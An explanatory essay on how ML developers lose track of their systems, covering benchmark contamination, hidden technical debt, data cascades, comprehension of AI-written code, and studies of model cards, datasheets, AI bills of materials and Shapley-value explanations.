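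OLMoTrace depends on the Allen Institute publishing its training data. Kimi K2.5 has public weights, but a fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can check claims about the data directly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for test questions, including reworded ones. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the institute had reported results. Olmo's developers have since corrected the mistake. If the data had been private, outsiders could have suspected the problem from the model's answers but not confirmed it.

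They also found a reworded equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and of 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. Standard filters look for shared strings of text, and no single method they tried caught more than 6.5% of these equivalents. The MBPP result is unsurprising, since its problems involve common routines, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code will contain. More worryingly, training on reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test, raised scores on the other half by 10 to 11 percentage points, even when such questions made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items. A model can therefore do well on questions it has never seen because it was trained on very similar ones, even if it doesn't reason well in general.

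Training data can be published without anyone having read it. Spiesberger and colleagues used eight powerful chips for about two days to prepare 260 gigabytes of text for their search. The text covered all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data.

Openness can also expose errors in the records themselves. Tang and colleagues wanted models trained on the same data in the same order but from different starting weights. The developers of PolyPythia, an open family of models made for such comparisons, had released some under that description. Tang and colleagues found that these had started from the same weights, and had to train two replacements.

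## Why do developers lose track of systems they built?

PolyPythia's developers misreported a simple fact about some of their own models, even though they had all the code, data and weights. Developers often lose track of such facts, such as which programs use a model's output or what a former colleague did to the data.

### Changing anything changes everything

Programmers call the extra work that a shortcut creates later technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) argues that machine learning systems build up this debt in places where engineers seldom look, because the systems' behaviour depends on data as well as code. Its ten authors, all at Google, wrote from experience and did not measure how often each problem occurs.

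One of their rules is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's income from two sources, a program that reads payslips and a model that guesses from spending. If their errors are independent and equally large, the best combination gives each source a weight of 0.5. Then the payslip team improves its program and halves its typical error. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, so the payslip program now deserves

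(1/0.5²) / (1/0.5² + 1/1²) = 4/5.

When the lender retrains its model, the weight on the spending estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although nobody has touched that estimate.

Leaving the lender's model alone can be worse. Suppose the payslip program has always read incomes $500 too low. With a weight of 0.5, this lowers the combined estimate by $250, and the lender's model has learned to add $250 to compensate. If the payslip team fixes the error without telling anyone, every estimate becomes $250 too high.

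The payslip team may not know that the lender's model uses its output. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. A team saves its model's predictions in a shared file, and another team starts using them. For example, a bank's marketing department might use risk scores to decide whom to offer a credit card. The new cards change people's debts and therefore their later risk scores. An engineer who noticed the scores drifting would have little reason to look for the cause in marketing.

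Developers also lose track of the code that prepares data. They add one source at a time, each with its own steps for downloading, merging and sampling, until they have what Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle. In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbers and gives the model both the old and the new ones to ease the transition. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model, which still relied on them for some products, stops working properly. They also give examples of exceptions that a team has to remember: one input was recorded incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, another does not exist before 7 October, and the program that calculates a third must treat data from before and after 1 November differently.

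In ordinary software, a compiler can trace which parts of a program depend on which others. Comparable tools for data were far less common in 2015, so an engineer could easily create a long chain of data dependencies without noticing.

### Faults that take years to appear

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who were applying AI in fields such as medicine, farming and wildlife conservation. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. Almost all (92%) had experienced at least one data cascade, a problem in the data that causes further problems later in a project, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

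Data problems can stay hidden for a long time because developers usually test a model on data collected in the same way as the training data. One team's system for detecting traffic violations failed when the weather moved its cameras slightly. Models for detecting eye disease, trained on clean images, failed on images with specks of dust. Another team predicted where poachers would strike, and learned from patrollers only after deployment that its data was missing most of the attacks, which meant that even a model that fit the data perfectly could lead patrols to the wrong places.

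Poor documentation triggered cascades for 11 interviewees (20.8%), making it the least common of the four triggers that Sambasivan and colleagues identified. The most common, at 54.7%, was the unpredictability of the physical world, as with the cameras. The others were a lack of subject expertise and conflicting incentives between developers and the people who collected their data. A robotics team lost four months of medical data because its collaborators had changed the format and essential details were missing. By contrast, a team collecting data in a Nordic ocean took such thorough notes that they included the time of a lunch break, which later helped the team save much of its dataset.

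The 20.8% figure probably understates how much records matter, since good notes can also help a team diagnose faults with other causes, such as a moved camera. The 92% figure is harder to generalise because the researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts and chose fields where data are scarce. Of the interviewees, 74% had to collect data from scratch. A company that predicts clicks on its own website would have fewer of these difficulties, though it might have many undeclared consumers.

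### Who knows what in a development team

Data scientists and software engineers usually divide responsibility for a machine learning product. The data scientists explore the data and try out models, often in notebooks (documents that combine code with its results). The engineers then turn the chosen model into a product. Sculley and colleagues warn that when researchers and engineers work too separately, the researchers' model can become a black box to the team that runs it.

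A later paper, *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It combines 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 participants in total. Many data scientists knew little about software testing, many engineers knew little about machine learning, and they often disagreed about who was responsible for what. The final code shows which model the team chose, but not the experiments that led to the choice. If a data scientist dropped an input because it was unreliable in winter, an engineer who sees only the finished program may put it back, thinking it will help.

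Nine of the 50 studies report problems with documentation, including decisions that people lose track of over time because nobody wrote them down. Seven report trouble tracking versions of data, which left practitioners unable to answer questions such as "Which data was this model trained on?" Ten describe internal privacy and security rules that restrict who may see the data. Such rules can be justified, but the person who has to repair a model may not be allowed to read the records needed to understand the fault.

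These counts show how many studies mention a problem, not how many teams have it, and a study that did not cover data versions could not report problems with them. Eleven studies also mention hidden dependencies or tangled designs. This is some confirmation of what the Google engineers described, but it is not fully independent because their paper inspired much of this research.

Small firms have different difficulties. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups but also at other companies and in a city's analytics office. Knowledge about data and models usually passed from person to person in conversation, and only the interviewee from the city office described deliberately writing it down. Relying on conversation can work well for a small team in one room, but the firm loses knowledge when someone leaves. One company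 in the study had dismissed an engineering team that would not explain its work.

A lack of money also limits what a small firm can know about its models. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs found that its model sometimes got unpredictably worse when retrained on more data. A richer company could train several versions and compare them, but this one could not afford to. It saved every version of its data and models only because Google had given it free storage. Small firms also rely on services from larger ones, and undocumented changes to these services introduced errors into one company's data.

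### Code that an AI wrote

Until recently, someone had to write each piece of code, so at least one person had usually understood it. This is no longer a safe assumption. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. Researchers have begun to test whether engineers understand such code as well as code they write themselves.

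Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming tasks. Each participant wrote one program working alone and another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third task. They did not know that their understanding would be tested. The experimenter then planted four errors in each program they had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

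| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found errors spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |

People understood the code they had produced with AI less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. The estimated times allow for differences between participants and tasks, and the gap between the first two columns only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The chatbot also cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half. Saving ten minutes is worth a search that takes 30 seconds longer, unless one of the missed errors is serious. Participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept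 more of the chatbot's code took longer to find errors. One admitted to stopping as soon as the tests passed, and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

The gap looks larger with coding agents, which edit a user's files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent. The others had a chatbot that offered only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what changing a certain line would do.

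The agent's users produced better web pages but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, at least 79% of the chatbot's users understood their code better than the average user of the agent did. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did about as well as the others, because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it. Students with more background knowledge built better first versions when they used the chatbot but not when they used the agent, so a manager could not have told from the agent users' finished work who understood it.

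Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards than those without. They also cite a 21-person study by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in understanding, though a study that small could easily miss a moderate one.

None of these experiments used a real machine learning pipeline, which accumulates exceptions over years. The participants worked for an hour or two on programs they would never need again, so they had little reason to study the code. A professional who will have to repair a program may read it more carefully. On the other hand, a short Java function is among the easiest code to understand afterward, and several of Oertel's participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. The models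 were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes that require users to examine the code, so users may learn even less about it but also have less need to understand it.

### Can the AI explain it instead?

A reasonable reply is that developers no longer need to keep all this in their heads, because an AI that can write code can also explain, test and document it, and remains available after staff leave. AI-written code is also very different from a neural network's weights. It consists of named steps in a form people designed to be readable, so an engineer who doesn't understand it now can still learn to later.

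*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which one group of developers wrote code with or without AI and a second group then extended it without AI. The second group's speed did not differ significantly between the two kinds of code. This suggests that code written with AI need not be harder for the next person to work with, even if its first author understands it less. The paper also mentions earlier research in which participants said that the coding assistant Copilot helped them understand, test and document code.

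However, people do not always get this benefit. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), programmers did tasks in an existing program they had not written, and 10 of 15 said Copilot did not help them understand it. Several had used Copilot only to generate code. One said it supplied whole functions without discussing the changes, "which made me feel out of the loop".

In Balepur's experiment, the agent summarised every change it made, but its users still understood less. The six who asked it to explain the code answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for those who pasted in the task's requirements. Students who translated the requirements into technical terms averaged 74.3%. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 77.7%, though there were only seven of them and they knew more to begin with. Students whose programs had a larger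 share of comments tended to score lower. These comparisons suggest that people learn more from working on code than from receiving a description of it, but they are exploratory and don't show that explanations are useless, since confused students may be the ones who ask for them.

Tests have a similar limit. In Oertel's experiment, every program had passed the researchers' tests before the search for errors began, and people still understood some programs better than others. Tests can show that a program does what the tester intended. If one model misinterprets a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass without doing what was requested.

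An AI also can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. It can read in the code that a lending program rejects scores above 0.7, but not that a manager chose 0.7 in a meeting to satisfy a regulator. AI-assisted work could be better documented than earlier work, because people give agents their instructions in writing. If those instructions include reasons like the manager's, a company that stores them with the code will have a record of intentions that human programmers seldom left.

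### Versions, logs and tests of data

Engineers can keep track of a system without relying on anyone's memory. Model cards and datasheets help, but people have to write them, whereas software can do much of the following automatically.

Version control for ordinary code records who changed each line and when. For data, tools such as DVC calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one value in a file changes, and store it alongside the code. An engineer can then find the exact data used to train an old model. The main difficulty is storage. A team that saves a complete copy of a one-terabyte dataset every day will have 365 terabytes after a year. If only 1% of the data changes each day and the tool saves just the changes, the total is about 4.6 terabytes.

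Sculley and colleagues also recommend keeping a frozen version of any input that another team controls, and switching to a new version only after checking it. This would have protected the lender from the payslip team's sudden correction. But frozen inputs go out of date, and someone has to maintain the old versions.

Logging tools such as MLflow record the settings, code version and results of each training run. With these records, Nahar's practitioners could have answered many of the questions they could not, but only about steps that pass through the tool. If a colleague corrects a spreadsheet by hand, the log doesn't show it. Training logs also don't show who later uses a model's predictions. To track this, the Google engineers suggest restricting access so that other teams must identify themselves before reading a model's output. They also suggest labelling every data source and input,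 so that software can trace what depends on what. Google had a labelling system like this for predicting clicks on adverts.

Automatic tests of incoming data can catch some faults early. In one wildlife project in Sambasivan's study, the people collecting data often forgot to reset their GPS app, which then recorded a position every hour instead of every five minutes and made the data useless. A program that checked the gap between readings would have caught this on the first day. Another simple test compares the share of borrowers a model predicts will default with the share who do. Sculley and colleagues find it surprisingly useful, although a model that gave everyone the same average risk would pass. No such test would have shown that most attacks were missing from the anti-poaching team's records, because the data it had looked normal. To find that out, the team needed to talk to the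 patrollers before building the model.

These tools are better suited to the problems Sculley and colleagues describe than to those Sambasivan and colleagues found most often, because they can preserve what a team knew but cannot supply knowledge of poaching or medicine that it never had. Adoption is also a problem. In 15 of the 50 studies Nahar and colleagues reviewed, practitioners struggled with monitoring or planning for change, which teams often considered only after launch. The reviewers found much more agreement about the difficulties than about how to solve them.

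Sometimes an outside demand makes the work worth doing. One large company in Hopkins and Booth's study spent over six months of engineering time complying with the GDPR, the European data protection law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A company can do that only if it knows where the data are. The engineer they interviewed found the deletion requests a nuisance but said the company had come to understand its own data much better.

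## Does documentation inform the developers it is written for?

Version records and training logs mainly help the team that keeps them. A developer who downloads someone else's dataset or model depends on what its makers documented for outside users. Researchers have designed dozens of standard documents for this purpose, most of them since 2018. Datasheets, model cards and AI bills of materials are among the best known.

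### What the documents contain

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a specification sheet. A datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset, which its makers answer in plain language. The questions cover why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which tasks it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Many of the questions are factual, but some require judgment, such as "Are there any tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

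A model card does a similar job for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template has sections for basic details (such as version and licence), intended uses and users, training and test data, performance measures, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results section lists performance separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women. On Hugging Face, where developers share millions of models, the card appears on the model's page.

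An AI bill of materials is meant for software to read. It extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components that helps a company find which of its products contain a faulty component. The AI version also has fields for training datasets, known limitations and links to papers. If a dataset turned out to contain stolen medical records, a company with 500 models could search their bills for the dataset's name instead of reading 500 model cards.

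All of these documents are only as good as what people put in them. Suppose the developers of a loan model have to describe its limitations. They might write this:

> The model may be less accurate for some groups. Users should exercise caution.

Or they might write this:

> We trained version 2.3 on loans made in Germany from 2018 to 2022. In March 2026 we tested it on 2,000 borrowers who had repaid their loans. It wrongly rated as high risk 192 of the 1,600 born in Germany (12%) and 84 of the 400 born elsewhere (21%). We do not know why. We have not tested it on self-employed people. Do not refuse anyone on the basis of this score unless a loan officer has reviewed the case.

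The first version is true of almost any model, so a bank can't do anything with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) complains that safety sections often consist of such statements, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the developers tested it or which failures they saw. The second version gives the bank a result it can check and a reason to keep its loan officers involved. It also shows a difference that an average would hide. The model wrongly rated 276 of the 2,000 borrowers overall, or 13.8%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not suspect that foreign-born borrowers fared much worse. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that developers tend to report averages of this kind. The second version takes only slightly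 longer to write, but someone has to run the test first.

### Do developers write them?

In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, or about 43%, had a model card. Liang and colleagues found that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most people who downloaded a model could read something about it. Most cards (74.3%) covered training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation, and both of these shares were falling. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models covered these topics more often, with 39% including limitations and 47% including evaluation. The researchers identified sections by keyword, so they may have missed some.

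Cards have since become almost universal for popular models. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded foundation models with public weights, and 376 of the 500 had some information specifically about safety. Within this group, the number of downloads did not predict how much a card contained about safety and governance. The developer's identity was a better predictor. For instance, cards from Meta and Google used more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. This suggests that popularity alone does not push developers to write more, although a long list of vague warnings would also raise the count of safety terms. Chae and colleagues also report that developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models supplied their training data.

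The cards are also hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found information about usage under 97 headings. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needs. Roughly 65% mentioned safety tests and 60% mentioned bias, but often only in general terms. These shares look much better than those from 2022, but a sample of 100 can't show whether developers across the site have improved their cards.

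A far larger count from July 2026 is less encouraging. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to compile bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each.

| Information in the bill | Share of bills |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
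| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.76% |
| A description beyond placeholder text | 0.22% |

The dataset figure is well above the 7.1% of models that name a training dataset across Hugging Face as a whole, probably in part because this sample leaves out rarely downloaded models. The figure for limitations is close to the 17.4% from 2022, although the two studies used different methods.

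The lowest numbers need to be read with more caution. The tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 repositories, but other researchers have found one in many cards. The tool probably failed to recognise these statements, and it may have missed good descriptions too. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect which fields appear.

The tool also scores each bill out of 100, and the average was 54. But 20 of the 100 points are for required fields such as a serial number, which every bill contained. Of the 30 points available for model-card information, the average bill earned about six. A company that accepted any bill scoring over 50 would learn very little about the models it was buying.

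Documentation for datasets has similar gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) looked for a standard list of facts on the web pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites. The study first appeared in 2023 conference proceedings, so it describes older practice. Very few pages had more than half the information. Nearly all (95%) described tasks people had already used the data for, and 62% recommended uses, but only 2% mentioned uses to avoid. Of the datasets about people, only 5% had any information about consent.

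The sites differed in what information their pages gave. All the pages on OpenML and the UCI repository gave the licence or terms of use, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. All the Hugging Face pages had information about updates, while those on OpenML and UCI had none. Rondina and colleagues attribute many such differences to the forms that the sites provide, so a site might get more information by asking for it. They read only the page from which people download the data, and a related paper may contain more, though a developer in a hurry may not look for it.

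### An experiment with a skewed dataset

Gaps in documentation matter more if complete documents would help. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, reports an experiment on this question with 23 machine learning engineers, eight of whom were students. They had to plan software for a national chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to find faces in images from its shops and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

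Boyd gave each engineer 171 photographs of faces, selected so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men, but described them as a random sample from a larger dataset. She also gave eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, a datasheet in which she stated that the data were heavily male and white. She mentioned there that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to this use, but did not label that an ethical problem.

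The engineers worked for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, beginning with neutral questions about their plans and what the resulting model would be useful for. She waited until the end to ask whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
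| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never mentioned an issue was also the only one who never opened the datasheet.

This result supports datasheets only weakly because the experiment was small. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have spoken up unprompted either way, there would still be about a 15% chance of seven or more of them being in the datasheet group. Boyd writes that engineers with datasheets noticed problems earlier, meaning at an earlier stage of the session. She did not compare the groups in minutes because she could not always tell exactly when someone recognised a problem.

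The engineers' remarks while reading are perhaps better evidence than the totals. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first issue, while the other three were looking at the task description or the photographs. Two of the four were reading about consent. Another was reading how the photographs had been sampled, and this reminded the engineer that image software often has trouble with skin tones. One engineer dismissed much of the datasheet with remarks like "don't care", but after reading that nobody had analysed how the data's use might affect the people pictured, said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

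All 12 engineers without a datasheet named at least one issue by the end of the interview, so they apparently knew enough to see a problem but mostly lacked a reason to mention it. A manager might achieve much of what the datasheet did by asking the right question. Boyd recommends trying this, although she suspects that people who hear the same question at every meeting will learn to answer "no".

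*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) points out that both groups struggled to develop concrete plans for solving the problems they noticed. Many of Boyd's engineers wanted a more balanced set of faces but disagreed about what that meant. Some wanted equal numbers from each demographic group, some wanted to match the shops' customers or the US population, and one wanted to match the population of criminals. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one dropped the idea because facial features differ as well. Only two suggested anything that would protect privacy. The four who considered replacing the dataset all had datasheets. Boyd thinks the extra detail may have given them the confidence to reject the data, but four people are too few to be sure.

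The experiment took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. Boyd's datasheet also pointed out the dataset's main fault. Engineers will seldom find such frank documentation for the datasets that Rondina and colleagues studied.

### What happened when 42 models got better cards

Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards affect how often people download models. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The researchers posted 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the following week. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar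 models whose cards they did not change. They estimated the effect of the new cards by subtracting the change in downloads for these 92 models from the change for the 42.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving, on November 24, fell within three weeks of both postings and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. An increase in 16 models but not in 26 others is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

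Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that anyone understood the models better. Programs often download models automatically, so one program can account for more downloads than a hundred people who read the card carefully. A longer card might also attract downloads by making a model easier to find in a search or making it look more professional. And an informative card can reduce downloads, for example when a bank reads it, realises that the model is wrong for its customers and chooses another.

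A better test would ask readers what the model is for and when it is likely to fail. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study that came close to this, in which people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks. A significant proportion could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose. Other research they cite suggests that such readers understand more when they can also try inputs and see what the model does. Length is also a problem. A participant in one study expected to "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" of searching for a piece of information, and three of Boyd's engineers closed her datasheet because it was so long, though all three returned to it when they had questions.

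### What gets in the way

Boyd studied people reading a datasheet, while Amy Heger and colleagues studied people writing one. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), they interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from Gebru's datasheet. The practitioners often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. They also did not connect the questions with the harm a dataset might do, although prompting such reflection is one of the main arguments for datasheets. Fourteen people at one company can't represent the industry, but they had the questions in front of them and a researcher's full attention, which is more help than most developers get.

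Winecoff and Bogen, who work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, put such findings together. They analysed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 studies with evidence about how documentation works in practice. They identify four ways in which it might help:

- It could inform the people who later use the data or model.
- It could help teams with different expertise discuss risks.
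- It could prompt writers and readers to think about harm.
- It could improve development in general, for example by making people justify their choices, preserving knowledge when staff leave and giving auditors something to check.

The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the proposals suggest. Winecoff and Bogen say that research directly linking documentation to better governance is limited. There is some evidence from real workplaces that documentation helps discussion between teams. Practitioners often glance at a document and then arrange a meeting, so even a short or imperfect document can help them ask better questions. But this works best inside one organisation. A start-up that builds on another company's model usually can't question the model's developers, so it doesn't learn what they left out of the model card.

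Many of the obstacles stem from incentives. The people who write documentation often do not benefit from it, and practitioners see it as less relevant to promotion than product work. Companies rarely prioritize it unless a regulation or client requires it.

Documentation also takes time to write. In early trials of one detailed form, people needed two to three hours to fill it in for a single dataset, not counting the time to gather the information. People in a hurry leave questions blank or copy answers from a document about a different system. Those who wait until a project is finished may have forgotten much of what they need to write down.

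Practitioners who had to write documentation in a separate program made more errors and noted fewer relevant ethical considerations than those who could write it in the software they already used. The need for a separate program is one of the easier obstacles to remove, since a company can do so without changing what it rewards.

Some people know about a problem but can't do anything about it. At one company that researchers observed, practitioners recognised that race is complicated, but the company still recorded it in a few mutually exclusive categories because of business demands. A more detailed datasheet would have described that decision without changing it.

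Winecoff and Bogen chose studies that seemed informative instead of searching systematically, so their review can't show which obstacle is most common. It does help explain the low completion rates on Hugging Face. Many of the developers there share their models for free and have even less reason than an employee to spend time documenting limitations.

### Can software write the card?

Practitioners often ask for documentation to be automated, and automation has clearly increased the number of model cards with a section on environmental impact. Of the 639 cards with such a section in Liang's 2022 sample, 542 came from tools that trained the model and also wrote part of its card. Without those tools, only 97 of the 32,111 cards would have had one.

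Language models can now draft entire model cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes cards that an LLM generated for 48 popular models from their papers, settings files and other materials. Two other AI models checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. These checks found no errors in 26 of the cards and between one and three faulty sections, out of 34, in each of the other 22.

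Most of the errors were mismatches with a source, such as a wrong dataset size. Some resulted from contradictions in the developers' own files. For Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model, the paper gives 80 frequency channels while the settings file gives 128. A person writing the card could easily have made the same mistake.

Toma and colleagues also counted the empty sections in each kind of card, which gives a better idea of what software can and cannot detect.

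| Number of cards, out of 48, with nothing on | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| How the developers prepared the test data | 36 | 20 |
| How the developers prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Which training datasets they used | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

The software found technical details that people had left out. But it more often provided nothing on caveats and recommendations, and in 17 cases it could not identify which datasets the developers had used. When it did cover motivations, caveats and recommendations, its text was less similar to the human versions than it was in most other sections.

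These 48 models were also favourable cases, because the researchers had picked ones with long, detailed cards for the comparison. When they withheld one kind of source at a time, the generated cards worsened most without the papers. Yet Erfan's tool found a link to a paper for only 13.5% of models. Software therefore probably has the least source material for the models that most need a card. The checkers looked only for false statements, so an accurate card that omitted a serious limitation would have passed.

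A more modest use of language models is to reorganize cards that people have already written. When Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange the same 48 cards under standard headings, the typical card lost only 4.5% of its information. This would do much to solve the problem of 97 headings for usage. However, 147 of the 1,440 sections contained something that was not in the original. These additions were most common in sections such as intended users and ethical considerations, where the language model sometimes inferred intentions that the developers had never stated.

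Better language models will make fewer mistakes, but they can't recover what nobody recorded. Winecoff and Bogen's examples include why a team built a model, why it chose one source of data over another, what its legal reviewers concluded and whom to contact about it. A plausible guess can mislead developers more than a blank would. Suppose a bank removed postcodes from its loan model because its lawyers feared they would stand in for race. If a language model wrote that the team had dropped them to improve accuracy, a later developer who found that postcodes make the model more accurate would see no reason to leave them out.

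Some researchers think people should fill in documents by hand even where software could do it, because writing makes them consider the consequences of their work. Heger's interviews count against this, since the practitioners answered the questions themselves and still did not connect them to those consequences. Winecoff and Bogen also warn that overworked people may quietly automate the task, with nobody checking the result.

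It seems more sensible for software to record dataset sizes, versions and test scores, and for developers to record only the reasons for their choices. The software could prompt a developer for her reason when she makes a choice, while she can still explain it in one sentence.

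## Do explanations help people who build or use models?

A model card describes a model as a whole, but people also want to understand individual results. The developers of the imaginary loan model wrote in their card that they did not know why it wrongly rated so many foreign-born borrowers as high risk. To find out, they might pick some of these borrowers and apply a post hoc explanation method, which explains a model's output after the model has produced it. The most common methods use feature attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, or features.

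### Sharing out a score

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants with the formula

f = 10a + 20b + 30ab,

where a is 1 for people with a permanent job and 0 for everyone else, and b is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with both a job and a home scores 60. Someone with neither scores 0 and serves as the baseline, or point of comparison. The job alone is worth 10 points and the home alone 20, but the other 30 come only with both, so it isn't obvious who should get the credit for them.

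In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley solved a version of this problem in which players have to share the winnings of a game. Applied to a model, his method adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

| Order | Points the job adds | Points the home adds |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 10 | 50 |
| Home first | 40 | 20 |
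| Average | 25 | 35 |

The job therefore gets 25 points and the home 35, which add up to 60. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. f(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half, so the job's value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 40 = 25. With 30 features, each value involves more than 500 million sets, so SHAP, the best-known software for this, usually estimates the values from a sample. SHAP also uses the training data, rather than a single person, as its baseline.

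These attributions are correct but easy to misread. Without the job, the applicant's score would have fallen by 40 points, to 20, because a person who loses the job also loses the whole bonus for having both a job and a home. Someone who sees that the job contributed 25 points may conclude that the score would have fallen only to 35. If the bank accepts anyone who scores at least 30, that reader would expect the applicant to pass, but the applicant would have failed. An applicant with neither a job nor a home would gain only 10 points by finding work. The figure of 25 is the average of these two effects and does not predict either of them.

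One remedy is to give credit to groups of features, so that the job gets 10 points, the home 20 and the pair 30. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions when features are correlated, then takes this kind of approach. But grouping makes the explanation longer, since 30 features form 435 pairs.

### Would a higher income help?

Another example shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a model scores applicants only on income. It gives 40 points for the baseline income of $20,000 and 60 points to an applicant who earns $50,000, so the applicant's income gets an attribution of +20. The attribution is the same whether the score keeps rising with income or peaks at $45,000 and then slowly falls, but a pay rise would help the applicant only in the first case.

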